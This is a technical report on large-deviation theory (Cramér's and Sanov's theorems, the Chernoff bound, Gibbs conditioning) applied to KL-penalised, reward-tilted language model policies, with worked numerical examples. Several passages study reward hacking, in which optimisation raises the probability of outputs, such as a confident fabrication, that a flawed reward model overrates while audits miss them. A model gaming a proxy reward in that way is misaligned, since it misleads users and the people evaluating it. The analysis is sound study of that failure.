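# Large deviations and the Gibbs conditioning principle for reward-tilted language model outputs

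## What is a reward-tilted policy?

A reward-tilted policy is a language model that gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under an original model multiplied by an exponential function of the output's reward, a numerical score. Developers who want more helpful or safer text often train a model to increase its reward while penalizing it for drifting from its original behaviour. Ideally, this training produces the reward-tilted policy.

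The same distribution appeared earlier in large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink as samples grow. Under the theory's Gibbs conditioning principle, if independent draws happen to have an unusually high average score, each draw behaves, in the limit of many draws, as if it came from an exponentially reweighted distribution. Theorems about rare events therefore also apply to optimised language models, subject to important conditions.

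### Outputs, rewards and errors

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write as $\pi(y)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ for a fixed prompt. With the prompt fixed, the model is a probability distribution over complete responses $y$, which is also how Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) set up the problem in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. The base model $\pi_0$, which many papers call the reference policy, is this distribution before reward optimisation.

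A reward model is a second function, usually a neural network too, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers typically fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better. The fit is never perfect, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, accordingly separate a "gold" reward, which would match a user's preferences exactly, from the proxy reward that a developer actually has. The notation here comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*:

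$$U = V + X,$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $V$ the true value of the output and $X$ the error. A response with positive $X$ scores better than it deserves. Training sees only $U$.

The part of the reward model's error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless, because it does not change how the responses compare. The rest can be large even when the reward model looks well fitted. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, captures which of two responses people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, so the gap between proxy and gold reward can grow without bound even when the training loss is perfectly minimised.

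### KL divergence

The charge for leaving the base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the policy's own average of the log-ratio between its probabilities and the base model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once in ten, and an optimised policy gives each answer half the time. The policy's divergence from the base model is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx -0.294+0.805=0.511$ nats. A policy that always answers "no" has a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.303$ nats. The order of the arguments matters, since exchanging the two distributions changes the first figure to 0.368 nats.

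KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that the base model never produces.

### The penalised objective and its solution

The KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),\qquad \beta>0.$$

The first term rewards high scores. The second, as Kwa and colleagues describe its purpose, keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's errors are small. To find the best policy, define the candidate

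$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta U}\right],$$

where the normaliser $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $U=\frac1\beta\left[\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0)+\log Z_\beta\right]$. Put this into $J$, and the terms in $\log\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z_\beta-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)\right].$$

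The first term in the brackets does not depend on $\pi$. The second reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. So the reward-tilted policy is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by its KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$, divided by $\beta$. The argument requires only that $Z_\beta$ be finite, as *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops a Bayesian reading of the formula, in which the base model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. An output with zero base probability still has zero probability after tilting. If the rewards of two outputs differ by $d$, tilting multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output against the other by $e^{\beta d}$, regardless of what else the model might write.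 Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the units of reward.

Training may not reach this optimum. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

The literature uses $\beta$ for two quantities that are inverses of each other. In this report, $\beta$ is the tilt strength, the multiplier on reward in the exponent, as it is for Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. Kwa and colleagues, Tomihari and Sato, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's text as it generates, use $\beta$ for the penalty coefficient, which is the inverse of the tilt strength. In their notation, $\beta=0.1$ means a tilt strength of 10, and $\beta\to0$ is the limit of strong optimisation.

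### The cumulant generating function

The logarithm of the normaliser does more than normalise. As a function of tilt strength it is the cumulant generating function of the reward,

$$\Lambda(\beta)=\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta U}\right].$$

Differentiating once gives

$$\Lambda'(\beta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U e^{\beta U}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta U}]}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

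because the weights $e^{\beta U}/Z_\beta$ are precisely what turns a base-model average into a tilted one. The first derivative is thus the tilted mean reward. Differentiating the quotient again gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U^2]-(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U])^2$, the variance of reward under the tilted policy. Variances are not negative, so more tilt never lowers the mean proxy reward.

The cost follows from the same function. Averaging $\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0)=\beta U-\Lambda(\beta)$ over the tilted policy yields

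$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)=\beta\Lambda'(\beta)-\Lambda(\beta),$$

and its derivative, as Phan and colleagues show, is $\beta\Lambda''(\beta)$. The KL divergence therefore rises with tilt strength as long as the reward still varies across the tilted policy's outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add an exact expression for the benefit: the gain in mean reward over the base model, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions.

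Developers often fix a KL budget $\varepsilon$ instead of a penalty, and ask for the highest mean reward among policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\varepsilon$. The answer comes from the same family. Choose $\beta$ so that $\pi_\beta$ spends exactly $\varepsilon$. Since $\pi_\beta$ maximises the penalised objective, every other policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\right),$$

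and for a policy within the budget the bracket is not negative. No such policy can beat $\pi_\beta$. Sweeping $\beta$ then traces the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes. On a finite list of outputs the curve has an end: the divergence climbs towards $-\log$ of the base probability of the top-scoring outputs, and a larger budget buys nothing more.

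Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the budgeted solution is unique. They also prove that a policy within the same budget whose mean reward is $\eta$ below the optimum lies within $\beta\eta$ nats of the tilted policy. So any method that stays within the budget and gets nearly all of the available reward produces a policy close to the tilted one, however it works.

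### Hard conditioning and best-of-N

Tilting makes high-reward outputs more likely, while hard conditioning draws outputs from the base model and discards every one whose reward falls below a threshold $t$. The remaining outputs keep their relative base probabilities, so each has probability $\pi_0(y)/P_{\pi_0}(U\ge t)$, and the divergence from the base model is $-\log P_{\pi_0}(U\ge t)$. If one draw in a thousand meets the threshold, the divergence is $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats. Kwa and colleagues study this selection rule alongside the KL penalty and suggest that it could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. One can also condition on a batch, drawing $n$ outputs together and keeping them only if their average reward meets the threshold, so some outputs in an accepted batch may fall below it. The Gibbs conditioning principle concerns this kind of batch conditioning.

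Best-of-N draws $N$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without using a threshold. Its divergence from the base model is at most $\log N$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the sharper value $\log N-(N-1)/N$ when draws never tie, which is about 3.6 nats for $N=100$.

Soft best-of-N, which Phan and colleagues analyse and credit to Verdun and colleagues, connects best-of-N to tilting. Like best-of-N, it draws $N$ candidates, but it then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. It converges to ordinary best-of-N as $\beta$ goes to infinity with $N$ fixed, and to the reward-tilted policy as $N$ goes to infinity with $\beta$ fixed.

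### Light and heavy tails

A real language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so its rewards are bounded and $Z_\beta$ is always finite. Because there are so many possible outputs, theory usually treats the reward as a random variable with no upper bound, and then $Z_\beta$ can be infinite. The right tail of $U$ is light if $e^{tU}$ has a finite average under the base model for some positive $t$, and heavy otherwise. A normal distribution has a light tail, and the tilt exists for every $\beta$. An exponential distribution with $P(U>x)=e^{-x}$ also has a light tail, but the tilt exists only for $\beta<1$. A tail that falls like a power of $x$ is heavy, and no reward-tilted policy exists for any positive $\beta$.

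Although real rewards are bounded, Kwa and colleagues treat a reward or an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### Four outputs

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the base model rarely produces the high-reward ones. At $\beta=1$ the unnormalised weights are 0.5, $0.3e\approx0.815$, $0.15e^2\approx1.108$ and $0.05e^3\approx1.004$. They sum to 3.428, so $\Lambda(1)=\ln 3.428\approx1.232$. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the second row of the table. The mean reward is 1.763 and the KL divergence is $1.763-1.232=0.531$ nats.

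| Policy | A (U = 0) | B (U = 1) | C (U = 2) | D (U = 3) | Mean U | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.546 | 1.655 |
| Hard conditioning, U ≥ 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.250 | 1.609 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.713 | 0.566 |

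Best-of-4 diverges slightly more from the base model than the tilt at $\beta=1$ does, and its mean reward is slightly lower. Hard conditioning diverges almost as much as the tilt at $\beta=2$, but its mean reward is about 0.3 lower. The tilt at $\beta=2$ raises the probability of response D from 1/20 under the base model to nearly 2/3.

Whether that is welcome depends on D's true value, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly. Response D might be the best answer of the four, with $V=3$ and $X=0$, or a confident fabrication that the reward model scores as if it were expert, with $V=0$ and $X=3$. The tilted probabilities are the same in either case, because the formula uses only $U$. If D is good, mean true value rises with the proxy reward, from 0.75 in the base model to 1.76 at $\beta=1$ and 2.55 at $\beta=2$. If D is a fabrication, mean true value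 rises from 0.60 to 0.88 and then falls back to 0.60, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Checking the reward model on typical outputs may not show which case holds. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) describes a base model that produces bad outputs with small probability $\epsilon$, and a reward model that scores them $\gamma$ above the good ones when their true value is 1 below. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, the reward model's mean squared error on base-model samples is only 0.004, and an audit of a few hundred samples would probably find no bad outputs. Yet at a tilt strength of about 6.9, half of the tilted policy's outputs are bad.

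High-scoring outputs are rare under the base model, and optimisation makes them common. An output that scores far above what the base model usually produces may be good, or its score may be a reward model error.

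## How rare is a high average reward?

If we draw $n$ outputs independently from the base model and average their rewards, then for large $n$ the average is nearly always close to the base model's mean reward $\mu$, and an average well above $\mu$ is rare. Cramér's theorem gives the exponential rate at which the probability of such a high average shrinks as $n$ grows. This rate depends only on the cumulant generating function $\Lambda$.

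Harald Cramér published the result in French in 1938, and *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018) is an English translation. In *Large Deviations and Applications* (1991), Dembo and Zeitouni credit him with first stating it for distributions that have densities. Herman Chernoff extended it to general distributions in 1952.

Write $S_n=U_1+\dots+U_n$ for the total reward of the batch, and define the rate function

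$$I(a)=\sup_{\beta}\,\{\beta a-\Lambda(\beta)\},$$

where the supremum (in ordinary cases, the maximum) runs over all real $\beta$. Suppose that $\Lambda(\beta)$ is finite for every $\beta$, as it is whenever rewards are bounded. Then for every $a>\mu$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log P_{\pi_0}\!\left(\frac{S_n}{n}\ge a\right)=-I(a).$$

In other words, $-\log P = nI(a)+o(n)$, where $o(n)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $n$. A factor of $\sqrt n$, $n^{10}$ or even $e^{\sqrt n}$ in front of the exponential does not affect the limit.

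The full theorem is a large-deviation principle, which covers other sets of averages. For an ordinary interval, the exponent is the smallest value of $I$ on it, because the most likely average in the interval dominates the probability. The rate function increases above $\mu$, so the smallest value for averages of at least $a$ is $I(a)$. This rule does not extend to single points. For example, a fair coin tossed an odd number of times never gives an average of exactly one half, although $I(1/2)=0$.

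### The Legendre transform

The operation that turns $\Lambda$ into $I$ is the Legendre transform, and it has a simple picture. Plot $\Lambda(\beta)$ against $\beta$. The curve passes through the origin with slope $\mu$, and it bends upwards because its second derivative is a variance. Now draw a straight line of slope $a$ through the origin. If $a$ exceeds $\mu$, the line starts out above the curve, and $I(a)$ is the greatest vertical gap between the two. The gap stops widening where the curve has become as steep as the line, which happens at the $\beta$ that solves

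$$\Lambda'(\beta)=a.$$

If we slide the line down until it just touches the curve, it becomes the tangent at that $\beta$ and crosses the vertical axis at $-I(a)$.

Since $\Lambda'(\beta)$ is the mean reward of the tilted policy, the maximising $\beta$ is the one that makes this mean equal to $a$. At this $\beta$, the maximum $\beta a-\Lambda(\beta)$ equals the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model, by the formula found earlier.

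Conversely, Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, shows that the slope of $I$ at $a$ is the tilt strength $\beta$ and that the curvature there is $1/\Lambda''(\beta)$. Raising the required average by a small amount $h$ therefore adds about $\beta h$ per draw to the exponent.

Three reward distributions have rate functions in closed form.

| Reward under the base model | $\Lambda(\beta)$ | $I(a)$ | Tilt with mean $a$ |
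|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ | $\mu\beta+\sigma^2\beta^2/2$ | $(a-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ | $\beta=(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ |
| Coin, 1 with probability $p$, otherwise 0 | $\log(1-p+pe^{\beta})$ | $a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$ | $\beta=\log\frac{a(1-p)}{(1-a)p}$ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | $-\log(1-\beta)$ for $\beta<1$ | $a-1-\log a$ | $\beta=1-1/a$ |

For the coin, $I$ is infinite outside the interval from 0 to 1 because no average can fall there. Near the mean, the rate function of every finite-variance distribution in the table is approximately the Gaussian one, $(a-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Touchette uses this to separate small deviations, where the central limit theorem and the rate function give essentially the same estimate, from large ones, where they do not.

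### The upper bound

The first half of the proof is an inequality that holds for every $n$. Take any $\beta\ge0$. If the total reward is at least $na$, then $e^{\beta(S_n-na)}$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is still positive. The probability of the event therefore cannot exceed the average of this exponential, which is Markov's inequality in exponential form:

$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n\ge na)\le e^{-n\beta a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta S_n}\right]=e^{-n\beta a}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta U}\right]\right)^n=e^{-n[\beta a-\Lambda(\beta)]}.$$

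The middle step needs independence, which lets the average of a product split into a product of averages.

Each $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and the best one has the largest exponent. Negative values cannot help when $a>\mu$. Jensen's inequality gives $\Lambda(\beta)\ge\beta\mu$, so for negative $\beta$ the bracket is at most $\beta(a-\mu)$, which is below zero. Maximising over $\beta$ thus produces the rate function, and

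$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n\ge na)\le e^{-nI(a)}.$$

This is the Chernoff bound. Its optimal multiplier is the tilt strength $\beta$ that solves $\Lambda'(\beta)=a$, although the argument so far does not involve a tilted policy.

For the four-response prompt from the previous section, the tilted policy at $\beta=1$ has mean reward 1.763 and a KL divergence of 0.531 nats, so $I(1.763)=0.531$. By the bound, the probability that 20 base-model responses have an average reward of at least 1.763 is at most $e^{-20\times0.531}$, or about 1 in 41,000.

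### The lower bound

The true probability could be far smaller than the upper bound. The second half of the proof rules this out by changing the distribution of the draws to one under which the rare event is typical. Dembo and Zeitouni credit Cramér with introducing this step to large deviations theory.

Fix the $\beta$ with $\Lambda'(\beta)=a$ and imagine drawing the batch from $\pi_\beta$ instead of $\pi_0$. The average reward now settles around $a$. Each output's base probability equals its tilted probability multiplied by $e^{-\beta U+\Lambda(\beta)}$, and for the batch these factors multiply to $e^{-\beta S_n+n\Lambda(\beta)}$. Base-model probabilities can therefore be written as weighted averages over tilted draws:

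$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n\ge na)=e^{-nI(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\!\left[e^{-\beta(S_n-na)}\,\mathbf 1\{S_n\ge na\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The identity is exact. The expectation on the right is the whole prefactor that the limit theorem neglects, and it is never more than 1, which proves the upper bound a second time.

It remains to show that the prefactor does not shrink exponentially. Poisat, in an exercise for students, keeps only the batches whose total lies between $na$ and $na+b\sqrt n$ for some fixed $b>0$. In that window the weight is at least $e^{-\beta b\sqrt n}$, so

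$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n\ge na)\ge e^{-nI(a)-\beta b\sqrt n}\;P_{\pi_\beta}\!\left(na\le S_n\le na+b\sqrt n\right).$$

Under the tilted policy, the window starts at the mean and has a width comparable to the standard deviation of the total, so its probability tends to a positive constant by the central limit theorem. When we take logarithms and divide by $n$, the term from this probability tends to zero, and so does the term in $\sqrt n$, which becomes $\beta b/\sqrt n$. The lower bound therefore has the same exponent as the upper bound.

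The argument uses a tilt whose mean is $a$, so $a$ must be strictly below the highest possible reward. If $a$ equals the highest reward, every draw in the batch has to attain it, so the probability is $P_{\pi_0}(U=a)^n$ and no limit theorem is needed.

### Fifty successes in a hundred draws

Suppose an automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and 30% of the base model's responses pass. How often would a batch of 100 responses contain at least 50 that pass?

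The rate function for the coin gives

$$I(0.5)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}\approx0.2554-0.1682=0.0872.$$

The matching tilt strength is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.847$, which raises the odds of passing from 3:7 to 1:1. A batch of 100 outputs from the tilted policy then has at least 50 passes with probability 0.54. Under the base model, the bare exponential estimate of this probability is $e^{-8.72}\approx1.64\times10^{-4}$, or one batch in 6,100. Summing the binomial probabilities gives $2.21\times10^{-5}$, or one batch in 45,000, so the exponential estimate is more than seven times too large.

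The factor of seven comes from the expectation in the exact identity. A batch with $50+j$ passes has weight $(3/7)^j$ in that expectation, so only totals at or just above 50 contribute much. Under the fair coin, each of those totals has a probability close to $1/\sqrt{2\pi\cdot25}\approx0.080$, the peak height of a normal curve with variance 25. The weights $1+3/7+9/49+\cdots$ sum to $7/4$, so the prefactor is about $0.080\times1.75\approx0.140$. Multiplying the exponential estimate by this prefactor gives $2.29\times10^{-5}$, within 4% of the exact value.

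This is the Bahadur–Rao refinement, named after Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*. For rewards that are not confined to evenly spaced values, it reads

$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n\ge na)\approx\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{2\pi n\,\Lambda''(\beta)}}\;e^{-nI(a)},$$

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. For rewards with an even spacing $d$, when $na$ is a possible total, $d/(1-e^{-\beta d})$ replaces $1/\beta$. Höglund (1979) credits this second form to Blackwell and Hodges, a year before Bahadur and Rao dealt with the remaining cases. The distinction matters for the coin, whose spacing is 1. The first formula would give $1.54\times10^{-5}$, which is 30% too low.

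Changing the batch size while keeping the required pass rate at one half shows what the limit captures.

| $n$ | Exact probability | Bare exponential | Bahadur–Rao | Exact exponent per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.418 | 0.185 | 0.190 |
| 100 | $2.21\times10^{-5}$ | $1.64\times10^{-4}$ | $2.29\times10^{-5}$ | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | $6.07\times10^{-40}$ | $1.38\times10^{-38}$ | $6.09\times10^{-40}$ | 0.090 |

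The last column, $-\frac1n\log P$, falls towards 0.0872 as the theorem requires. But the bare estimate of the probability gets worse, and is too large by a factor of 2.8, then 7.4, then 23. This is because it omits a prefactor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The omission makes the ratio of the estimate to the true probability grow like $\sqrt n$, but its effect on $-\frac1n\log P$ is only of order $(\log n)/n$, which tends to 0. For a guarantee at a particular $n$, *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (Zhu, Li and Hayashi, 2022) derives simple upper and lower bounds that are tight within a factor of $89/44$, about 2, for all parameter values.

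Hard conditioning on an event of probability $P$ has a KL divergence of $-\log P$ from the original distribution. Keeping only batches with at least 50 passes therefore gives a KL divergence of 10.7 nats for the whole batch, of which 8.7 come from the rate function and about 2 from the prefactor.

The ordinary normal approximation is less accurate than the refinement here. The pass count has mean 30 and standard deviation 4.58, so 50 is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. The normal tail beyond that point is $6.4\times10^{-6}$, less than a third of the true probability. The approximation's exponent per draw, $(0.2)^2/(2\times0.21)\approx0.0952$, is wrong, so the factor by which it misses the true probability grows exponentially with $n$.

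Suppose that one pass in thirty is a mistake by the checker, so that 1% of base-model responses are bad but pass. The tilt that raises the pass rate to one half multiplies the probability of every passing response, good or bad, by $5/3$, so the bad ones rise to 1.67% of responses. In a batch selected for having at least 50 passes, the expected share of mistakes among the passes is also one in thirty. The share doesn't change in either case because a checker with only two scores gives its mistakes the same score as real successes. With a reward model that has a finer scale, the share can rise if the model's mistakes tend to receive the highest scores.

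### Single draws and infinite $\Lambda$

Cramér's theorem describes averages over many draws, and its limit gives no information about a single draw. The Chernoff bound holds at $n=1$ but can be very weak. For the coin, it bounds the probability that a single reward is at least 0.5 by $e^{-0.0872}\approx0.92$, while the true probability is 0.3. For a Gaussian reward, the bound on the probability of exceeding the mean by one standard deviation is 0.61, while the true probability is 0.16. The tokens of one output can't simply replace the independent draws, because each token depends on those before it. Yang and colleagues do prove a large-deviation principle in the length of the output, but they assume independent tokens and an additive reward.

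The other limitation comes from the tail of the reward. In the exponential example, $\Lambda(\beta)$ is infinite for $\beta \ge 1$, but the theorem still applies unchanged because every average $a>1$ has a tilt of $1-1/a$, which is below 1. As $a$ grows, the tilt and the slope of the rate function both approach 1.

With a slightly different tail, some averages may not be the mean of any tilted policy. For example, if rewards are positive with density proportional to $e^{-x}/(1+x^3)$, then $\Lambda$ and its slope are finite at $\beta=1$, but $\Lambda$ is infinite for $\beta>1$. No tilted policy therefore has a mean above $\Lambda'(1)$. For higher averages, the rate function continues as a straight line. The lower-bound proof above fails there because no tilted law has the required mean, but Dembo and Zeitouni note that a more sophisticated proof covers every case.

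If $\Lambda(\beta)$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$ and the mean is finite, the best multiplier in the Chernoff bound is zero. Then $I(a)=0$ for every $a$ above the mean, and the bound on the probability is just 1. High averages still become rare as $n$ grows, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential in $n$. This can happen even when the variance is finite. Touchette gives a power-law example in which the central limit theorem holds and the rate function is zero everywhere.

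## Why is KL divergence the price of leaving the base model?

Sanov's theorem, from 1957, offers a reason for reward training to penalise KL divergence rather than another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The probability that $n$ independent outputs from the base model $\pi_0$ look like a sample from a policy $\pi$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$.

Cramér's theorem follows only the average reward of a batch, while Sanov's theorem follows how often each response occurs. Suppose there are $K$ possible responses, each with positive base probability. Draw $n$ outputs and let $\hat\pi_n(y)$ be the fraction of them equal to $y$. These fractions form the empirical distribution of the batch, also known as its type. For a set $S$ of distributions,

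$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log P_{\pi_0}(\hat\pi_n\in S)=-\inf_{q\in S}\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0),$$

provided that every member of $S$ is a limit of interior points of $S$. The lecture notes *Entropy 2025 part 1* (2025) give separate upper and lower bounds for other sets. If $S$ is a small ball around $\pi$, the exponent approaches $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ as the ball shrinks.

### Counting types

The proof for a finite set of responses requires only counting. *The Method of Types*, a survey of the technique, traces similar arguments to Boltzmann's work in statistical physics.

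Fix a type $q$. Every sequence of $n$ outputs with this type has the same base probability, because $y$ occurs exactly $nq(y)$ times in it:

$$\prod_y \pi_0(y)^{nq(y)}=e^{-n[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)]},\qquad H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y).$$

If we drew from $q$ instead of $\pi_0$, each of these sequences would have probability $e^{-nH(q)}$. Their total probability cannot exceed 1, so there are at most $e^{nH(q)}$ of them.

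There cannot be many fewer. Under draws from $q$, the most probable type is $q$ itself. Its probability divided by that of another type $q'$ is

$$\prod_y\frac{(nq'(y))!}{(nq(y))!}\,q(y)^{n(q(y)-q'(y))},$$

and the inequality $m!/k!\ge k^{m-k}$ shows that this ratio is at least 1. Each of the $K$ counts is a whole number from 0 to $n$, so there are at most $(n+1)^K$ types, and the most probable one has probability at least $(n+1)^{-K}$. At least $(n+1)^{-K}e^{nH(q)}$ sequences therefore have type $q$.

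Multiplying the number of sequences by the base probability of each cancels the entropy $H(q)$:

$$(n+1)^{-K}e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)}\le P_{\pi_0}(\hat\pi_n=q)\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)}.$$

The probability of $S$ is a sum over at most $(n+1)^K$ types, so it is at most $(n+1)^K$ times the largest term. It is also at least as large as any single term, and for large $n$ some type in $S$ has a KL divergence as close as we like to the infimum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ removes the polynomial factors in the limit.

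The four-response prompt from earlier has base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A batch of 20 with 3, 5, 6 and 6 copies of A to D closely resembles the tilted policy at $\beta=1$. About 6.5 billion sequences have these counts, each with probability $5.4\times10^{-17}$, so their total probability is $3.5\times10^{-7}$. The KL divergence of this type from the base model is 0.519 nats, which gives an upper bound of $e^{-10.39}\approx3.1\times10^{-5}$ on that total. As with Cramér's theorem, the exponential estimate can be far too large at moderate $n$.

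### The direction of the divergence

In Sanov's exponent, the first argument of the KL divergence is the distribution being imitated, and the second is the distribution the samples are drawn from. The penalty in reward training, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, has the same order. The machine-learning literature usually calls this reverse KL, while forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$.

The earlier yes-or-no example shows the difference. The base model answers "no" 10% of the time, and the policy answers "no" 50% of the time. The probability that 100 base-model answers contain exactly 50 "no"s is $5.2\times10^{-24}$, and the exponent per draw is close to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=0.511$. The probability that 100 policy answers contain exactly 10 "no"s is much larger, $1.4\times10^{-17}$, and the exponent per draw is close to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)=0.368$.

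The two directions differ most when one distribution never produces a response that the other does. A policy that always answers "no" has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats, since a batch of $n$ base-model responses is all "no" with probability $10^{-n}$. Its forward KL is infinite because the policy never produces a "yes". The usual penalty, reverse KL, therefore stays finite when a policy drops responses but is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the base model cannot.

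### From distributions back to averages

The average reward of a batch is the mean of $U$ under the batch's empirical distribution, so Cramér's exponent for an average of at least $a$ must be the smallest KL divergence from the base model among distributions with mean reward at least $a$. Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues (2018) draw this for three outcomes in *Lecture 14*. The possible distributions form a triangle, and a straight line marks off the region where the mean reward is at least $a$. The exponent is the KL divergence of the point in that region closest to the base model.

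For the checker that passes 30% of responses, a distribution is specified by its pass rate $q$. The divergence $q\log\frac{q}{0.3}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.7}$ increases for $q$ above 0.3, so its minimum over pass rates of at least one half is 0.0872, at $q=0.5$. This is the exponent the Legendre transform gave.

With more than two responses, many distributions share a mean, and the tilted policy is the closest to the base model. Let $\pi_\beta$ have mean $a>\mu$, and let $\pi$ be any policy with mean at least $a$. Splitting the log-ratio at $\pi_\beta$ gives

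$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\Lambda(\beta)\ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)+I(a).$$

The minimum is therefore $I(a)$, and only $\pi_\beta$ attains it. On the four-response prompt, a policy that gives A probability 0.412 and D probability 0.588 has the same mean reward, 1.763, as the tilt at $\beta=1$. Its KL divergence is 1.369 nats, compared with 0.531 for the tilt.

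### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The Donsker–Varadhan formula relates KL divergence to exponential averages. For any function $f$ of the response with a finite exponential average,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^f]=\sup_\pi\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\}.$$

It also works in the other direction, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ equal to the supremum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^f]$ over functions $f$. Skoglund, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, proves it from an identity that becomes, with $f=\beta U$,

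$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\Lambda(\beta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The left side is the KL-penalised objective multiplied by $\beta$, so the formula is the same calculation that solved the training problem. The maximum of the objective is therefore $\Lambda(\beta)/\beta$.

Because the formula holds for every $f$, it also limits quantities that training does not optimise. Take $f=tX$, where $X$ is the reward model's error and $t>0$. Then every policy satisfies

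$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tX}]}{t}.$$

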